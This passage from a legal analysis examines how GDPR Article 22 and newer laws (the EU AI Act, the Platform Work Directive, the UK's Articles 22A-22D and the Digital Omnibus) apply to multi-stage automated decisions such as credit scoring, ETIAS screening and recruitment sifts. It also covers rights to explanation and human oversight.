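The problem grows when there are more than two organisations. Suppose that company A estimates people's incomes from their bank transactions, company B uses A's estimate to calculate a credit score, and lender C uses B's score to decide on loans. If C draws strongly on the score, B is making automated decisions, but it is less certain whether A is too. Taken literally, the *SCHUFA* holding does not cover A, because B, which receives A's estimate, has no contractual relationship with the applicant to establish or refuse. But the argument about a gap in protection applies well to A, because B may be unable to explain the income estimate, just as a bank cannot explain SCHUFA's score.

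Reliance on the first output can also weaken along a chain. Suppose a low income estimate produces a low score nine times in ten, and C refuses nine in ten people with low scores, whatever the reason for the score. A low estimate then leads to a refusal by this route about 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). With four such links, the figure falls to about 66%. The first output then no longer determines the result in "almost all cases", even though each company almost always follows the previous one.

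Several suppliers can also share the influence. If B combines five estimates from five companies with equal weight, perhaps none of the five has a determining role, and responsibility falls most naturally on B. It would be different if one estimate could produce a failing score by itself, for example if B failed anyone whose estimated income was below a certain level. The supplier of that estimate may not know that B uses it this way. The *SCHUFA* test can in principle handle these cases, but only if someone can reconstruct the whole chain, which an applicant cannot do from a two-line refusal sent by C.

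### Public authorities and ETIAS

The *SCHUFA* holding concerns contracts, while Palmiotto writes about migration and asylum, where officials formally make most decisions. In one case she describes, the Canadian authorities revoked the refugee status of two sisters who had fled Somalia. The main evidence was a photo comparison by facial recognition software, which suggested that the sisters were Kenyan citizens. Palmiotto uses the case, which the GDPR did not govern, to illustrate "automated evidence". She places such evidence outside Article 22 because a human weighs the output with other factors. After *SCHUFA*, that conclusion seems hasty. If an authority revoked status in almost every case with a photo match, the match would have much the same role as a poor credit score, unless the Court confined its reasoning to contracts.

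Palmiotto does not want people's protection to depend on winning this argument. She points to the Court's cases on air passenger data, which set limits on automated risk assessment without asking whether its output was a decision. In those cases, the Court required a human to re-examine each positive result individually before the authorities take any measure against the person.

ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation system, combines several of these difficulties because officials will handle only the applications that its database checks or screening rules flag. Palmiotto concludes that Article 22 covers the automatic approvals. Even if it does, they can still be lawful, since EU law can authorise automated decisions. She adds that the Law Enforcement Directive may apply instead of the GDPR where authorities assess security risks.

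An official will make each ETIAS refusal, so on paper none is automated. But if officials refused nearly everyone whom the screening rules flagged, the reasoning in *SCHUFA* suggests that the hit would be the decision. Nobody can measure this yet. Palmiotto expected ETIAS to start in mid-2025, but Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, reported in mid-October 2026 that the application portal was not open. Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, considered a launch in 2026 unlikely.

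### What the person can find out

OQ had wanted to know how SCHUFA arrived at her score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU said what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not adequately explained the logic of its assessment. The agency gave her nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcement accepted this. When CK challenged the authority, the Vienna administrative court saw signs that the information she had was wrong, because it showed her with very good credit while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite.

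The CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, because without one she could not effectively contest the decision. However complex the system, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It cannot just hand over an algorithm or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. An expert in the Vienna case had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

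An agency can no longer refuse outright to explain by citing trade secrets. One that considers the information secret must give it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The EU Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret.

Regulators have started to enforce the duty to explain. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to give meaningful information about automated refusals of credit cards. The company had answered customers with boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen. SCHUFA has introduced a new scoring model and a free online account where people can see their data and score. PwC Legal's *Financial Services* links these changes to concerns about transparency that grew after the two judgments.

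In a multi-stage process, though, one explanation may not be enough. To take an invented example, Dun & Bradstreet could tell CK that her score would have been higher if she had lived at the same address for longer. It might not know whether the higher score would have got her the phone contract, because the operator sets the cutoff, and the operator may know nothing about the address. CK would need explanations from both companies to learn what would have changed the outcome, but the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers the operator only if its own refusal was also an automated decision.

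## New legislation on automated decisions, 2024 to 2026

The EU's AI Act (2024) includes a right to an explanation that, unlike the GDPR's, also covers some decisions humans make based on the output of certain AI systems.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that normally make a system high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, deciding on welfare benefits and examining asylum applications. The provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, have separate duties.

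A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This can apply if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, looks for patterns in earlier decisions, or performs "a preparatory task to an assessment". The last condition would again allow the old defence that a model only prepares a human's decision, but a listed system that profiles people is "always" high-risk.

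In the recruitment example, the employer's model evaluates individual applicants, which is profiling. This makes it high-risk both when it rejects the 600 and when it sorts the other 400 into tracks, and it would be high-risk even if it only gave recruiters a score. How carefully the recruiters work does not affect this classification, although it can decide the outcome under Article 22.

The exemption does leave a gap at earlier stages of a decision. Suppose that separate software turns CVs into a table of qualifications and often fails to recognise foreign degrees. The Act's preamble cites turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, so this tool may well be exempt, even though a missing degree can lead the next model to reject the applicant. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies and has to document that assessment. The Act's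 definition of AI also excludes software that only executes rules written by people, as Hildebrandt had feared, so the Act would probably not cover the visa streaming tool.

Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. One of the 250 applicants on the temporary track could therefore learn that a model had put her there, even though a recruiter read her file. But these rules do not give her a right to have anyone reconsider the choice of track.

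The right to an explanation is harder to use when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. The right applies to a decision "taken by the deployer", meaning an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A bank that buys a finished score arguably does not use the credit agency's system. If so, the agency is the deployer but the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant may have to argue, as in *SCHUFA*, that the score was itself a decision.

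These rules have little practical effect so far. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the amendment postponing the Act's deadlines has been in force since July 2026. The duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* links the delay to late standards, guidance and national authorities. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter but covers only high-risk systems, so it probably won't apply until December 2027 either.

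**Human oversight.** The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must assign the oversight to people with the necessary skills. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of the bias. Overseers place too much trust in the output while working for the deployer, and the causes include their motivation and their organisation as well as the software's design. But only the provider has a duty to enable awareness of the bias. That duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that bias occurred often requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been.

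Meeting these duties therefore does not take a decision outside Article 22. An employer could buy a well-designed system and assign trained recruiters to it, and the recruiters might still confirm whatever it suggests. The Act concerns whether people can oversee a system, while the test under Article 22 concerns what they actually did in reaching a decision. Oversight under the Act does not have to include a human looking at every case, so an employer might comply by monitoring the model's overall performance while nobody opens any of the 600 rejected files. The Act's preamble also states that people keep their existing rights regarding solely automated decisions.

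### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive (2024) covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. Its definition of automated decision-making systems includes those that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting the people who do the work, for example on recruitment, assignments, pay or account suspension. Because the definition includes systems that only support decisions, it avoids most of the argument over "solely" in Article 22. If a manager assigns shifts using a model's ranking of couriers by reliability, the Directive covers the model even if the manager considers each courier carefully.

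Platforms must tell workers what kinds of decisions these systems take or support, and must evaluate the effects of those decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that a system took or supported, and can have important decisions reviewed. Only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or make any other equally damaging decision. A courier who gets fewer shifts is guaranteed a human decision only if the loss is equally serious.

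The rule on closing accounts requires a human to make the decision, but it doesn't require that person to exercise independent judgment. A manager could comply with its wording by closing the ten lowest-ranked accounts every month. To guard against this, the Directive requires platforms to give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to override the systems' decisions, though this helps only if they use that authority.

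In 2023 Veale, Silberman and Binns examined the Commission's draft in *Fortifying the algorithmic management provisions in the proposed Platform Work Directive*. They considered it well drafted overall, but expected fierce lobbying against it and resistance to its application. They wanted more transparency before and after decisions, and a stronger standard for human reviewers to apply. The stronger standard matters a lot in a process with several steps. If a courier's reliability score fell because a restaurant was slow, a reviewer who only checks whether the software followed the platform's rules will uphold the score. The final Directive requires platforms to correct decisions that infringe a worker's rights, but an inaccurate score may not infringe any clear right.

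The Platform Work Directive does not cover a warehouse employee whose shifts depend on similar software, unless the work is organised through a platform. It also has to be implemented through national legislation, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the Directive against a private platform.

### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

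The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK's post-Brexit version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", a test that had previously existed mainly in guidance. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, "the extent to which the decision is reached by means of profiling".

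The wording on profiling helps applicants in a multi-stage process because it makes an earlier automated step relevant to whether later human involvement was meaningful. A recruiter who relies on the model's score for most of an assessment has a weaker claim to meaningful involvement than one who barely looks at the score. But the law sets no threshold for how much profiling is too much, and it does not define "decision". For the 250 applicants, a court would still have to determine whether the relevant decision was the recruiter's, about a temporary post, or the model's earlier choice of track.

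The words "in the taking of the decision" would also have mattered in the 2020 exam grades dispute, because it is doubtful that they cover the teachers' earlier rankings. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when human involvement is or is not meaningful, so they could settle a case like this one or declare a token check enough. The *SCHUFA* judgment doesn't bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

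The larger change is in what the law permits. The old Article 22 allowed solely automated decisions with significant effects only under its three exceptions. Under the new rules, similar limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. For other data, a controller can use most of the ordinary lawful bases, including its own legitimate interests. (It cannot use the new basis of "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime and needs no balancing against the person's own interests.)

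The employer in the example could therefore reject the 600 applicants automatically without getting their consent or showing that this was necessary for a contract. It would have to tell them about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they asked. That could be better than an unenforced prohibition, but applicants would have to ask for human intervention themselves, and if 20 of the 600 did, no person would review the other 580 applications.

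The Act's data protection provisions are all in force, according to *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?*, which the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, wrote for online services that moderate users and content. But this guidance still describes the old Article 22 and its three exceptions, so a company that followed it would be stricter than the new law requires.

The ICO advises services to map the workflows across their safety tools, find where they make decisions, and work out which of those are solely automated. In its example, a social media service runs a tool that estimates whether a user is a bot and disables every account that scores above a threshold. The ICO treats this as solely automated. It takes a different view if a person meaningfully weighs several outputs, including those of profiling tools, before acting. The employer could use such a map to see that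 600 applications never reach a recruiter, but not to establish whether putting someone on the temporary track is a decision.

The regulator's view of effects is close to the realised-effects reading that Binns and Veale discussed. The same ban may significantly affect one user, for example by costing them money, but not another. Judging each ban by its effect on the user is fairer to individuals than classifying all bans the same way, but the service may not know that someone earns a living from their account until it has disabled the account.

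### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part that postpones the AI Act's deadlines is already law. Another part, which would amend the GDPR, included a new version of Article 22.

The Commission's wording dropped the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions. Under this wording, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. The two versions can lead to the same result, but the new one reads as a conditional permission. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by solely automated means.

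This would change the meaning of "necessary". At present, the option of having a human decide may count as a less intrusive means, which would rule out the contract exception. In its accompanying recital, the Commission told controllers to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but they would not have to compare these with a human decision.

The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty, and a good argument supports it. Humans could make almost any decision if the employer or lender hired enough staff, so under a very strict test of necessity, the contract exception would almost never apply. Authorities are not always that strict, since the Austrian authority accepted the energy supplier's automated refusal as necessary.

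EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban. That overstates the change a bit, since such decisions would still have been lawful only under the exceptions. The recruitment example illustrates EDRi's concern. The employer could automate the 600 rejections without explaining why it didn't hire more recruiters, and a person would get involved only afterwards, for applicants who asked.

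The proposal would have done little to address the complications Binns and Veale describe, because it did not define "decision" or explain how "solely" applies to a process with several steps.

**The Council's drafts.** The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, dropped the change to Article 22 from their first compromise draft in February 2026. EDRi welcomed this in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In April, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Council's presidency reinstated a milder amendment that keeps the prohibition, the right and the GDPR's existing exceptions. The presidency moved the point about contracts into recital 38, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if it could also be made without automation.

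The move matters because a recital carries less weight than an article. But courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "necessary" is unclear enough for recital 38 to make a difference. An employer could cite it to defend an automated sift, but would still have to show that the sift was necessary in some sense and not just cheaper.

In June the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) reported that the fourth draft made no further change to the article or the recital. A joint draft report from two European Parliament committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

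The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the two can start only then. As of December 2026, the EU's Article 22 therefore still has its original wording.

The package could also affect access requests from people at the end of a chain of systems. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A controller could raise that objection against a rejected applicant who wants her data in order to challenge the rejection. The May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) instead requires the controller to demonstrate an "abusive intention", which would protect her much better.

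The other part concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Under the Council's October position, as Cornelißen describes it, such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind the codes. A company that estimates incomes from coded bank records would probably still be covered by the GDPR if it sent the estimates back to a lender that knows who the customers are, because passing the data to someone who can identify them would count as processing personal data. A company that processes the data on the lender's behalf would remain under the GDPR throughout.
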